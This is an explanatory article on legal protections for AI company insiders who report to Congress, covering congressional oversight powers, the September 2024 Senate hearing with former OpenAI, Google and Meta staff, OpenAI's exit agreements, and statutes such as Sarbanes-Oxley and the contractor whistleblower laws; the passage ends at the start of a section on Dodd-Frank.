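# Congress as a protected recipient of disclosures by AI company insiders

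## How a private employee's report reaches Congress

An AI company insider makes a disclosure to Congress by giving non-public facts about a private AI developer to a member or committee of the United States Congress. The insider may be a current or former employee, a contractor or a board member. The report may concern a violation of the law, a misleading public statement, or a danger that no law yet forbids.

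A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting or similar harm. A protected recipient is a person or body to whom an insider must make the report for that protection to apply. A statute that protects reports to a regulator may not protect an engineer who goes to a senator instead.

Federal civil servants have had a statutory right to inform Congress since 1912, but private employees have no general equivalent. Some industries have their own whistleblower statutes, but the technology industry does not, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which gives the House of Representatives nonpartisan advice on working with whistleblowers. Technology workers have to rely on broader laws, such as those on workplace safety and securities fraud, when those laws cover their case. The AI Whistleblower Protection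 Act, which members of both chambers introduced in May 2025, would give AI workers their own statute.

### What Congress can do with a report

Congress's power to investigate comes from its power to legislate. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court called the power of inquiry "an essential and appropriate auxiliary to the legislative function", and in *Watkins v. United States* it extended that power to laws that are only "proposed or possibly needed". A committee can therefore question an AI developer about a dangerous model without suspecting a crime, as long as Congress might legislate on the subject.

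The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), the standard handbook on the subject, describes two kinds of oversight, which the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished in 1984. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself, for instance at annual budget hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it relies on outsiders to report problems and then concentrates on those. The manual gives an example from 2014, when CNN and an inspector general reported on long waits for care at veterans' hospitals and on the deaths of patients still waiting. Members of both parties investigated, and Congress passed legislation in response.

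An AI insider is a fire alarm in this sense, but Congress has less power over a private AI company than over the veterans' hospitals. The hospitals belong to the government, so Congress sets their budget and the Senate confirms the officials who run them. Neither power extends to a private company, though Congress can still inquire, publicise and legislate. Members can also press a regulator to take up a case, or make a referral, which is a request that an agency or prosecutor investigate. *The Power to Investigate* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn for clients facing congressional inquiries, stresses that the executive branch can still decline to prosecute.

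Unless it passes a law, Congress cannot order a developer to stop training or selling a model. A committee also cannot reinstate a dismissed researcher or award damages. Those remedies come from the Labor Department or the courts, and only where a statute or legal doctrine provides them. *Working with Policymakers as a Whistleblower*, a guide from the whistleblower-support non-profit The Signals Network, adds that Congress pays no rewards and cannot prevent a lawsuit, although members can try to deter one by speaking up for the source.

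Congress also has no duty to act. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers* states that a congressional office may pursue even an allegation of crime, pass it on or leave it alone. The Signals Network warns that the process can last a month or several years, and that some disclosures lead to nothing.

### Members, committees and the two parties

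"Going to Congress" can mean approaching any of several different bodies. A member is a single senator or representative, with a personal office whose staff handle correspondence and help constituents with federal agencies. A member can write to a company, publish a staff report, talk to the press, or request an inquiry from the Government Accountability Office, which audits and investigates for Congress. But a member acting alone cannot issue a subpoena or convene an official hearing, so a company that ignores a letter from one senator may face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

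Committees hold the compulsory powers. Each chamber's rules define its committees' jurisdictions in broad subject terms, so several committees can claim the same company or model. The Congressional Research Service says coordination between House and Senate committees is uncommon. Committee staff do much of the investigating and, according to the manual, have the expertise that complicated subjects demand. They may be a better audience for an insider's technical warning than a personal office, where the same aide may also handle constituents' problems with late benefit payments.

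The party that controls a chamber, called the majority, chairs its committees and normally decides who receives a subpoena. The minority's senior member on a committee is called the ranking member, and committee staff work for one side or the other. House chairs can typically issue subpoenas alone, but most Senate chairs cannot. Gibson Dunn's survey of the rules as of May 2025 found that in the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had unrestricted authority. Three other committees let the chair proceed if the ranking member did not object within 48 to 72 hours. The rest required the ranking member's consent or a committee vote, which a united majority can win.

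An engineer may not foresee the consequences of choosing one office over another. An ally in the minority can listen, write letters and generate publicity, but usually cannot force the company to hand anything over, whereas a committee chair who is interested can. The Signals Network suggests choosing a member who has a record on the issue, has a record of helping whistleblowers, or represents the place where the insider lives or works. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who testified in 2021, worked with the offices of members who had focused on technology companies and sat on the relevant committees.

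### From a private call to a public hearing

Most disclosures begin with a private call or meeting with congressional staff. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress* recommends providing a short summary with a timeline at this stage, without documents. The insider can instead give staff a "roadmap", a list of records that Congress could request. If the company later produces them, Congress gets the records without the insider having to copy them.

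Handing over documents is a larger step. The law does not restrict Congress from receiving and using a company's trade secrets, but it may restrict the person who supplies them. The Ombuds warns that an employer may call supplying them theft. Sources can easily miss this difference, since an aide can truthfully assure them that the office is allowed to have the file.

An insider may also give members or staff a closed briefing, which suits technical subjects and information that would be dangerous to publish. A committee that wants a firmer record may ask for a transcribed interview, which is voluntary and led by staff. Covington's *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), another law firm's guide, notes that many non-public witnesses testify this way. The rules for depositions, which are more formal and sometimes compulsory, technically do not apply, but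 lawyers refer to them when negotiating the terms. Witnesses typically do not take an oath, but a false statement to congressional staff can still be a felony. The interview may not stay private, because staff can use it in a later hearing or published report.

Testimony at a public hearing is the most public way for Congress to use an insider's information, and it ends any prospect of anonymity for the witness. The hearing may follow a long staff investigation or come within days of a news story. Haugen testified under a "friendly subpoena", which a committee sometimes issues to a willing witness so that the law compels the testimony.

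### Four kinds of protection

An insider needs protection against four separate things, and a law that protects against one may not cover the others.

The most familiar protection is against dismissal and other punishment at work. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), reports that no federal statute covers private-sector whistleblowers by default, though many statutes cover particular industries and subjects. California, home to most of the leading developers, forbids retaliation against workers who report a violation of law to a government agency or within their company, but this doesn't cover an employee who reports a serious danger when the company has broken no law. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, another California act, in force since the start of 2026, expressly protects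 certain AI whistleblowers. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate clearly established public policy, but LawAI notes that even a lawyer may struggle to predict how a court will apply that doctrine.

Contracts can also restrict what an insider says. A non-disclosure agreement forbids a person to reveal a company's confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it rests on public facts. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers combined the two, and departing employees had to sign or give up their vested equity. When this became public, the company apologised and promised to drop the terms. A ban on retaliation does not by itself cancel such a contract. Under some whistleblower statutes, no agreement can waive the rights the statute grants, and a court may refuse to enforce a silence clause on grounds of public policy. Without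 a clear statutory provision against waiver, the insider has to decide whether to report before knowing whether a court would enforce the contract. An employer can also sue for defamation, and the Ombuds notes that even a meritless suit can badly disrupt a career.

The third risk is criminal liability, because wrongful disclosure of a trade secret is a crime as well as a ground for suit. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 grants immunity from both prosecution and suit if the person discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But testimony at a televised hearing is hardly "in confidence", and an insider who warns about a lawful but hazardous model is not reporting a violation. The Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution shields members of Congress and their aides from suit over legislative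 acts, and House offices plan their handling of sensitive material around it, but it does not protect the source who gave them the material.

The last kind is protection of identity. Clause 21 of the House Code of Official Conduct forbids the House to reveal a whistleblower's identity publicly without that person's written consent. The Signals Network's guide, which describes the rule as adopted in January 2021, lists two further exceptions: the person has already gone public, or two-thirds of a committee vote that disclosure serves the public interest. The Senate had no comparable rule when the guide was published. The House rule covers only people who have engaged in "protected whistleblowing", so this protection too may not formally apply to an AI worker whose report no statute protects. A company can also identify a whistleblower by working out who knew a particular fact, a problem that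 the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Infosec Guidance* describes with the phrase "facts are their signature". The rule does not prevent this, because it binds only the House.

### Why the right to inform Congress does not bind a private employer

The federal protection in 5 U.S.C. 7211 covers only government workers. Under that section, the right of "employees" to petition Congress, or to give information to a committee or member, "may not be interfered with or denied". The limit to government workers comes from the section's history and its place in the U.S. Code, not from its wording.

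Fisher (2005), in *National Security Whistleblowers*, traces the provision to a dispute between Congress and two presidents. In 1902 Theodore Roosevelt barred federal employees, on pain of dismissal, from trying to influence legislation except through their department heads. In 1909 William Howard Taft also barred them from answering congressional requests for information without authorisation. Legislators objected that they would hear "only one side of a case", the side that cabinet officers chose to present. Congress responded by passing the Lloyd-LaFollette Act of 1912, which guaranteed the right of "persons employed in the civil service of the United States" to inform Congress. A 1978 reform restated the guarantee in shorter form, within the title of the U.S. Code on government organization and employees, where "employees" means government employees.

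The legislators' argument would apply equally to a company whose executives are the only people who brief Congress on its models, but the statute they wrote does not cover such companies.

The First Amendment protects speech and the right to petition the government, but it restrains only the government, so it does not protect private employees from their employers either. A civil servant's employer is the government, which is why the Ombuds can trace public employees' right to contact Congress, in their private capacity, to the Constitution. Even public employees may lose in court if judges find that the government's interest in restricting the information outweighs the public's interest in learning it. An AI researcher has a constitutional right to write to a senator without being punished by the government, but a company that dismisses the researcher for it does not violate the First Amendment.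 Any protection from the employer has to come from a statute, a contract or a state court's view of public policy.

### Five questions for any case

Because the rules vary so much, the outcome in one case is a poor guide to the next. Five questions bring out the differences.

- **Whom does the law cover?** Most statutes cover current and former employees. Contractors, applicants and unpaid advisers may fall outside, which matters in an industry that hires outside testers to probe its models.
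- **For which subject?** Some laws protect only reports of a violation. Others extend to a "substantial and specific danger", a standard that covers serious, identifiable harm even where nobody has broken a law. Illinois applies it to employees generally, and the federal Whistleblower Protection Act applies it to civil servants.
- **To which recipient?** A statute may name Congress, a committee, a regulator or a supervisor. Where it says only "government agency", a senator's office may not qualify.
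- **With what remedy?** The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act forbids retaliation but, as the Ombuds notes, gives the victim no means of seeking relief. Other laws offer an administrative hearing or a jury trial. Deadlines run from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act.
- **What came of it?** The insider may have kept the job while the warning sank without trace, or lost the job over a warning that led to a new law.

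## The September 2024 Senate hearing with former AI company insiders

On 17 September 2024, William Saunders, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Each had worked for OpenAI, Google or Meta, or sat on OpenAI's board. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member. The official record, *Oversight of AI* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), lists the witnesses, and *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), published by the non-profit site Tech Policy Press, contains the full exchange.

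The hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. Company executives had testified at earlier ones, and Hawley said they always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said. He hoped that people who had left the companies would speak more frankly, but several of them had left under contracts that limited what they could say.

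### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, obtained OpenAI's exit agreement and described it in May 2024 in a passage that Futurism quotes. The agreement banned departing employees who signed it from ever criticizing OpenAI, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Employees who signed could still lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, if they later broke the terms.

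Technology workers often accept a lower starting salary in return for equity, which can make up most of their pay. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in the spring of 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a human. Time valued the equity at stake at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it made up around 85 percent of his family's net worth. By refusing, he remained free to criticise OpenAI, but he still had to keep its secrets because he had accepted confidentiality terms when he joined.

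Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the company's apology, in which chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published leaked documents showing, according to Gizmodo, that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers putting former employees' equity at risk. Altman may have signed without reading the clause, but his signature makes his ignorance of it harder to excuse.

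On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former staff. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it released most of them from the ban on criticism and promised not to cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo would keep his stake. A CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles noted an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. A former employee who had been released could now call OpenAI reckless, but might still be sued for revealing the facts behind that opinion, because the release did not cover confidential information.

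### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Saunders attached the full text for the senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024).

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' capabilities, risks and safeguards that outsiders do not, but have only weak obligations to share this knowledge with governments and none to share it with the public. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but under confidentiality agreements they can raise concerns only with the employer that may be causing the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law helps little because it focuses on illegal conduct,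 and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- **No ban on criticism.** A company would neither make nor enforce agreements against criticism about risks, and would not punish critics through their equity.
- **An anonymous channel.** Current and former employees could report concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
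- **Open criticism.** Staff could also speak to the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- **No retaliation as a last resort.** A company would not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The last principle is the most demanding for a company, which would have to tolerate the release of its own secrets. The signatories limited it by accepting that people should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should try it first. They did not say who would decide whether a channel was adequate or had failed, and a company and a worried engineer could easily disagree about that.

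The letter was a request to companies, not a proposal for a law, and they could ignore it without penalty. It did not name Congress among the bodies that should receive reports.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, to investigate the company's agreements. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid anyone, including privately held companies, to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission. The complaint therefore had a legal basis that the letter lacked. The SEC could act on it without deciding whether OpenAI's models were dangerous, because the alleged violation was in the contracts.

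In August, Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long sponsored whistleblower laws, wrote to Altman and asked for evidence that OpenAI had changed its agreements so that employees could report freely to federal authorities. His party was then in the minority, so he could not compel an answer.

### What each witness knew

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years as a member of technical staff. He was on the team, later called Superalignment, that looked for ways to understand and control advanced AI systems, and he resigned in February 2024. He testified that, for long periods, security weaknesses at OpenAI would have let him or hundreds of other employees bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. In his written statement, he referred to hundreds of other "engineers", a narrower group than employees.

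Saunders made the claim under oath and from his own experience, which gives it some weight. But he did not allege that anyone had taken a model, and he gave no dates or technical details that would let an outsider check his account. Omitting them may have protected OpenAI's security and Saunders himself, but it meant the senators needed more information to check the claim. They could have asked OpenAI for access records and security reviews from his time there. None of them asked him about the claim during the hearing.

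He also said that OpenAI resisted security measures that would slow its researchers, and often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do. The Superalignment team no longer existed, and its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources. Kokotajlo gave a similar account in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), estimating that nearly half the staff who worked on long-term AI risks had left within several months. Both men had left in protest, so their accounts do not independently confirm each other, but a committee could check the departures against company records.

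Other parts of Saunders's testimony did not depend on inside knowledge. He warned that OpenAI's new o1 model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. The company had announced o1 a few days before the hearing, seven months after he left, so he was presumably relying on published information. He also estimated at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophically dangerous AI within about three years. This was a forecast, although he said many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms.

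Toner had held the most senior position of the four. From 2021 until November 2023, she served on the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI, and she quit after Altman was dismissed and reinstated, according to Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats*. In September 2024 she was a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she wrote that serving on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

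Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, acknowledging limits on what she could discuss. Toner described two incidents that the press had already reported. In the first, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the deployment safety board, which was meant to coordinate safety between Microsoft and OpenAI. In the second, which took place after Toner had left OpenAI's board, OpenAI launched its GPT-4o voice assistant the day before a Google event, and people inside the company raised concerns that it had not fully kept its safety commitments.

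Hawley pressed Toner on an earlier public statement that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Toner said she would elaborate as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations", and returned to the incident in India. Hawley then read out Altman's assurance to the subcommittee that OpenAI carried out extensive testing and used independent audits before each release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that the real questions were how much was enough, who decided and under what incentives.

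Toner's careful answer gave Hawley no false statement by Altman to pursue. She may well have known more, but the senators did not learn it at the hearing, and nobody there suggested a subpoena or a closed session to get a fuller account. The later dispute between Meta and its former executive Sarah Wynn-Williams raised the question of how such contracts apply to testimony.

Mitchell, a computer scientist, had joined Google in 2016 and founded its Ethical AI team. She helped invent model cards, short documents that set out what an AI model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. From her own experience, she described how promotions and raises rewarded employees for launching products. Mitchell (2024) explained in *Written Testimony* that people who prevented harm had few visible results to show, because "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". She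 told the senators that companies often pointed to their responsible-AI teams but usually left them out of critical decisions.

Much of her evidence was scientific rather than confidential. She argued that developers rarely study how training data affects a model's behaviour, and compared this to baking a cake without knowing what the ingredients do. Other experts could have made the same argument from published research, but she added from her years in the industry that her own attempts to examine datasets for harmful content had met with little interest.

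Harris worked on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Facebook, later Meta, from 2018 to 2023, and said that neither team still existed. He recalled an acquaintance at the company who avoided such teams because nobody could prove in a performance review that they had prevented something. For the wider industry, he relied mainly on public sources, including a report by the campaign group Free Press on cuts to safety staff and policies. His account of lobbying came from his work on California legislation after he left Meta. He said industry lobbyists persuaded legislators to replace "shall" with "may", which made requirements optional.

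### Former and serving employees

None of the four witnesses still worked for the company whose conduct they described, which removed the most immediate form of retaliation. OpenAI could not fire Saunders, for example. Former employees can still be sued over confidentiality, have their equity threatened, or have their reputation damaged among future employers. Current employees face those risks too, and could also lose their salary and with it, perhaps, the money they need for a lawyer.

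One exchange showed that a serving employee can be in a more awkward position than an outside critic. Mitchell was by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although she was testifying in a personal capacity. Harris told the subcommittee that Hugging Face still hosted versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on data that included images of child sexual abuse. He added that he did not expect Mitchell to respond on the company's behalf. Mitchell, responding in public to an allegation she had just heard, said that she had not known about the problem and wanted to follow it up.

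Congress also gets older information when it relies on people who have left. Saunders's direct knowledge of OpenAI ended seven months before the hearing, and Toner's ended ten months before. Neither could give the senators an insider's account of how the company was treating the model it had just released.

Neither Hendrix's transcript nor the written statements of Saunders, Toner and Mitchell identify a lawyer or organisation that advised them, but the witnesses had clearly prepared. Saunders delivered his written statement almost word for word. Harris brought quotations from AI executives calling for regulation, because he expected senators to ask whether rules would harm innovation. Mitchell had already taken part in a Senate forum and several events with members of the House, and had met congressional staff. Blumenthal's remark about the limits on Toner's answers suggests that his office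 knew of those limits beforehand.

Fortune (2025) reported that Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, later filed a motion for twelve former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They wanted to submit a brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

### Not knowing whom to tell

Late in the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to expand on the need for whistleblower protection. Saunders said OpenAI's exit agreement had made him aware of the legal position of employees who want to talk about problems. He also found it "very unclear" which parts of the government had expertise in particular issues. He said employees wanted to reach somebody who would understand their concern and could act on it.

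Mitchell had tried to teach herself when a disclosure counts as whistleblowing and when it just breaks a non-disclosure agreement. She wanted an agency that an employee could call with a hypothetical question before taking any risk. At the time, she said, "it's you and you alone" against a rich company and its lawyers, as transcribed in Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024). She suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new employees during orientation.

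Toner said this uncertainty arose because the United States had so little regulation of AI. Many worrying practices were legal, and it was unclear whether existing whistleblower laws applied to them. An employee might have to guess whether a safety concern was financial enough for the SEC's protections to cover it. Bloomberg Tax noted that Frances Haugen could use those protections by claiming that Facebook had misled investors. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may not be able to make a claim like that.

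Blumenthal agreed that a company's failure to build safety features might be unethical and harmful yet fall outside a strict reading of whistleblower law. Saunders proposed extending protection to disclosures about suspected harm or risk to society, even without a suspected violation. The closest standard in existing law is "substantial and specific danger", but Saunders's wording was broader and would need limits before a court could apply it. An attendee who had worked on whistleblower protection similarly argued in *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, on the blog of Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, that focusing only on the line between legal and illegal conduct would postpone many of the important issues.

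Mitchell thought a new statute might not be enough. Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. She thought this made it trivial for a company to retaliate and claim another motive, which left current protections "virtually meaningless" as far as she could tell. This overstates the law, because employees do sometimes prove that a stated reason was a pretext. But her doubt is practical, since a researcher deciding whether to speak has to consider how hard it would be to prove retaliation, and a formal right does not remove that difficulty.

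The witnesses asked for a point of contact, clear legal channels and a "government-supported party" that could receive disclosures. They did not ask Congress to become that recipient, even though they were telling it their concerns. Mitchell took the SEC as her model, which has specialist staff and enforcement powers. A legislative committee would have to change how it works considerably to give the routine, confidential advice she described.

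### What has happened to the requests

Experts had already called for whistleblower protection at a hearing before Blumenthal and Hawley in September 2023 (Reeves, 2023, *Experts Highlight Need for Whistleblower Protections in Senate Hearing on AI Regulation*). The 2024 hearing added sworn accounts from people who had faced the problem themselves, and a statement from the subcommittee's chair that dangerous conduct could be lawful. It also put Saunders's security claim into the Senate record. But OpenAI had no witness on the panel to answer him, and the senators closed the hearing without announcing an inquiry into the claim.

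Eight months later, Grassley, by then chair of the full Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover reports of dangers as well as violations. The bill would address the witnesses' main legal complaint, but Congress has not passed it. California's new AI whistleblower law gives certain workers part of what the witnesses asked for.

The witnesses' wider requests have made less progress in Congress. Saunders wanted mandatory testing by third parties before and after a model's release, and an independent oversight body. Harris supported licensing and clear liability for harm. Blumenthal and Hawley had included several of these ideas in a bipartisan framework, and Blumenthal said at the hearing that a bill's text would be ready very soon. Congress has not enacted the framework. Toner also asked Congress to write into law a reporting requirement for advanced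 AI that the Commerce Department had proposed that month. President Trump revoked the executive order behind that proposal in January 2025.

OpenAI's decision to back away from its exit agreements had the most direct effect on insiders, but it came four months before the hearing, after press reports and employee complaints. The subcommittee continued to hear from company insiders after Republicans took control of the Senate. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025) records that in September 2025 the subcommittee took testimony from two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, on allegations that the company had suppressed research on child safety.

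## Sarbanes-Oxley and other laws that name Congress

Several federal laws protect private-sector employees who report to Congress. The best known is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron. Legislators wrote none of these laws with AI in mind. An insider who warns a senator about an AI model may be covered by one, several, or none of them.

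### What an employee must show under Sarbanes-Oxley

The act's whistleblower provision, 18 U.S.C. 1514A, bars a covered company from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening or harassing an employee because of a lawful report. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that investigates complaints under the act, gives the full text in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*.

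The report must concern mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of another federal law on fraud against shareholders. Danger to the public is not enough, so an engineer who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon has no Sarbanes-Oxley claim on that ground alone. She may have one if the company falsely told investors that it had tested the model for that ability. Wire fraud also covers some lies to customers, such as lying by email to get their money. The Labor Department's review board has held that a report of wire fraud need not involve shareholders, though some courts have required a connection to them.

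The employee must also "reasonably believe" that the conduct is a violation. Courts ask whether she really believed it and whether someone with her training and knowledge could have. She can meet this standard even if she turns out to be wrong. This helps AI staff, who often see only one part of a company's work, but they still need some basis for the belief. An engineer who knows that her team skipped a test, but knows nothing about what the company told investors or customers, would struggle to explain why she thought skipping it was fraud.

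An employee covered by Sarbanes-Oxley can report to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress", to a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to a supervisor. The act does not rank these recipients, so she need not go to the company or the SEC first. The member can belong to either party and need not sit on a relevant committee. The act does not mention congressional aides, although they handle most first contacts.

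Under a test that Sarbanes-Oxley borrows from aviation law, the employee must then show that her report was a contributing factor in the company's decision to punish her, even if the company had other reasons too. If she succeeds, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a dismissed research strategist did not also have to prove that the bank had meant to retaliate. The test partly answers Margaret Mitchell's objection that a company can easily claim another motive for a dismissal, because the company has to prove that the other motive would have been enough. But the employee must still show that the company knew or suspected that she had gone to Congress, and the secrecy that protects her at first can make this harder.

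An employee must file her complaint with the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation, or of the day she learned of it. If the department has not made a final decision 180 days after she files, she can start a new case in federal court and ask for a jury. If she wins, she is entitled to her job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. No employment contract can waive these rights, and a company cannot enforce an earlier agreement to settle such disputes in private arbitration instead of court.

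### Unlisted AI companies and the effect of a stock listing

Sarbanes-Oxley applies to a company that has registered a class of securities with the SEC, as it must before listing shares on a stock exchange. It also applies to a company that has to file regular reports because it sold securities in a registered public offering, and to subsidiaries whose finances are included in a covered parent's consolidated statements. Researchers at Google and Meta meet this condition because they work for listed groups. Researchers at an unlisted start-up usually do not, however large it is.

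The act can also protect employees of unlisted companies. An unlisted company may have to register, and so be covered, if it has more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders of record, though holders who received their shares as employee pay generally do not count towards the 2,000. The act also forbids retaliation by a public company's "contractor, subcontractor, or agent". In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that this protects the contractor's own employees. The case concerned private firms that ran mutual funds, which had no staff of their own who could report fraud. An engineer at an unlisted laboratory that supplies a listed company could try to rely on *Lawson*, but lower courts have been reluctant to protect reports unrelated to the contractor's work for the public company.

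An unlisted company can commit securities fraud, for instance by lying to investors in a private funding round. Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect an employee who reports that fraud to a senator, because the law covers the subject of the report but not the employer.

A stock listing would bring all of the company's employees under the act. It would also give them more to report, because a listed company has to describe its main risks and correct misleading statements. A false claim about safety testing in a prospectus or annual report could then become a securities violation. The act would still not protect a warning about a danger that the company had described honestly to its investors.

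### Federal contractors and particular industries

The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) collects dozens of other anti-retaliation laws. The table below compares Sarbanes-Oxley with seven that matter for reports to Congress.

| Law | Subject of the report | Congress as recipient | Where and when to complain | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
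| Sarbanes-Oxley, 18 U.S.C. 1514A | Fraud and breaches of SEC rules | Any member or committee | Labor Department, 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses |
| Defense and NASA contractors, 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Misconduct on a contract or grant; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A member or a committee's representative | Inspector general, three years | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
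| Civilian contractors, 41 U.S.C. 4712 | The same, for other agencies | A member or a committee's representative | Inspector general, three years | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| Rail, 49 U.S.C. 20109 | Breaches of rail safety or security law; misuse of public rail safety money | Any member or committee | Labor Department, 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay, up to $250,000 in punitive damages |
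| Nuclear, 42 U.S.C. 5851 | Nuclear safety law | Testimony before Congress | Labor Department, 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| Tax, 26 U.S.C. 7623(d) | Underpaid tax and tax fraud | "The United States Congress" | Labor Department, 180 days | Reinstatement, double back pay |
| Money laundering, 31 U.S.C. 5323(g) | Money laundering and related violations | Any member or committee | Labor Department, 90 days | Reinstatement, double back pay |
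| Dodd-Frank, 15 U.S.C. 78u-6(h) | Securities violations | Only for someone who has also reported to the SEC | Federal court, usually six years | Reinstatement, double back pay |

The rail, nuclear, tax and money-laundering laws would rarely help an AI insider, because a warning about a model seldom falls within the subjects they cover. The contractor laws are more promising because AI developers sell to the government. These laws also cover warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", so an employee need not point to a violation.

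Congress passed the defense law in 1986. It added the civilian one in 2013 as a four-year pilot and later made it permanent. Both protect employees of contractors, subcontractors and grantees. GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* and *Title 41—Public Contracts* list almost the same recipients for disclosures. Besides Congress, they include inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, law enforcement officials, courts, contract officials at the agency, and company managers who handle misconduct.

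The other subjects in these laws concern a contract or grant, but the danger provision has no such limit. The Recovery Act of 2009, a temporary spending law, protected warnings about a danger only if the danger was "related to the implementation or use of covered funds". Congress evidently knew how to write such a limit and left it out of the two permanent laws. Read literally, they would protect an engineer at a government contractor who warned about a model that the government does not use, though a court might hesitate to go that far.

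An employee who suffers retaliation complains to the inspector general of the agency that awarded the contract. The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate and report, and the head of the agency then has 30 days to grant or deny relief. If the agency head denies relief, or doesn't decide within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can sue and ask for a jury. According to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing*, everyone who decides the case must use the burden of proof that applies to civil servants, which is again the contributing-factor test.

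No employment agreement can waive these rights. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, the contractor laws do not mention arbitration, and in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020) a federal appeals court sent an employee's claim under the civilian law to arbitration. Both contractor laws refer to "an employee", which makes it less clear whether they cover former employees.

Both chambers have voted to change this. The Senate passed its *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* in May, and the House passed a different version under the same title in July. FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* says the legislation would expressly cover former employees and people who refuse to break the law. The House bill would also stop companies from using arbitration agreements to waive whistleblowers' rights, according to the Whistleblower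 Law Collaborative's *Whistleblower News & Articles*. The chambers had to agree on one text before it could go to the president. Newsroom America reported that the Senate's version was on the House's schedule for 30 November 2026.

### Dodd-Frank and *Digital Realty v. Somers*

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and direct access to a federal court, but an employee who tells only Congress can lose these advantages.

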